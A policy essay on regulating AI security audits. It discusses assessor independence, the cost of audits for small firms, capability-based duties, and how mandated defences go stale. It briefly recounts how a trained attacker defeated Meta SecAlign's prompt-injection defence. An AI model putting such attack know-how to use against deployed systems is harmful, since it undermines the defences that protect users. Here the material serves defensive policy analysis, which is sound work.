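A company under pressure may aim to pass inspections instead of stopping attacks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, or what makes an assessor independent. An assessor could agree to examine only part of a system and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole, or could examine controls it helped design. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may carry them out. But Anderson made much the same complaint about software evaluation in 2001, warning that vendors would choose lenient evaluators.

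Standards also go out of date quickly. A regulator might reasonably have made Meta SecAlign's type of training compulsory after it did so well against fixed injections, but Peng and colleagues' trained attacker then defeated it almost every time. A company that followed such a rule would have paid for a defence that no longer worked, and could still have shown a court that it had complied. Even quarterly tests can miss a product, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, two months after GPT-6 Astra. A rule that specifies the test, such as adaptive attacks by an independent team before each major release, would last longer than one that specifies the defence.

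Audits burden small firms more because they cost about the same regardless of company size. DSIT concludes that prices are unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations, but its figures support this better for ordinary software than for AI.

| Estimated yearly price per customer | Software security services | AI security services |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 39% cost less than £5,000 | 35% cost nothing |
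| £50,000 or more | 7% | 37% |

Some free AI services may be trials, as a few providers said theirs were still proofs of concept. A £50,000 security service would be a poor buy for a firm whose forecasting model uses only the firm's own accounts. A rule that applied to every firm would make such firms pay for protection they don't need, and would favour large developers that can spread the cost over millions of users.

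Lawmakers can avoid part of this by tying duties to what a system can do, as the EU does with its high-risk category. Company size is a poor basis for these duties, because a start-up with five employees can sell an agent that reads thousands of people's email. The start-up may be unable to afford a large security team, but it can still block the agent from sending messages or making payments.
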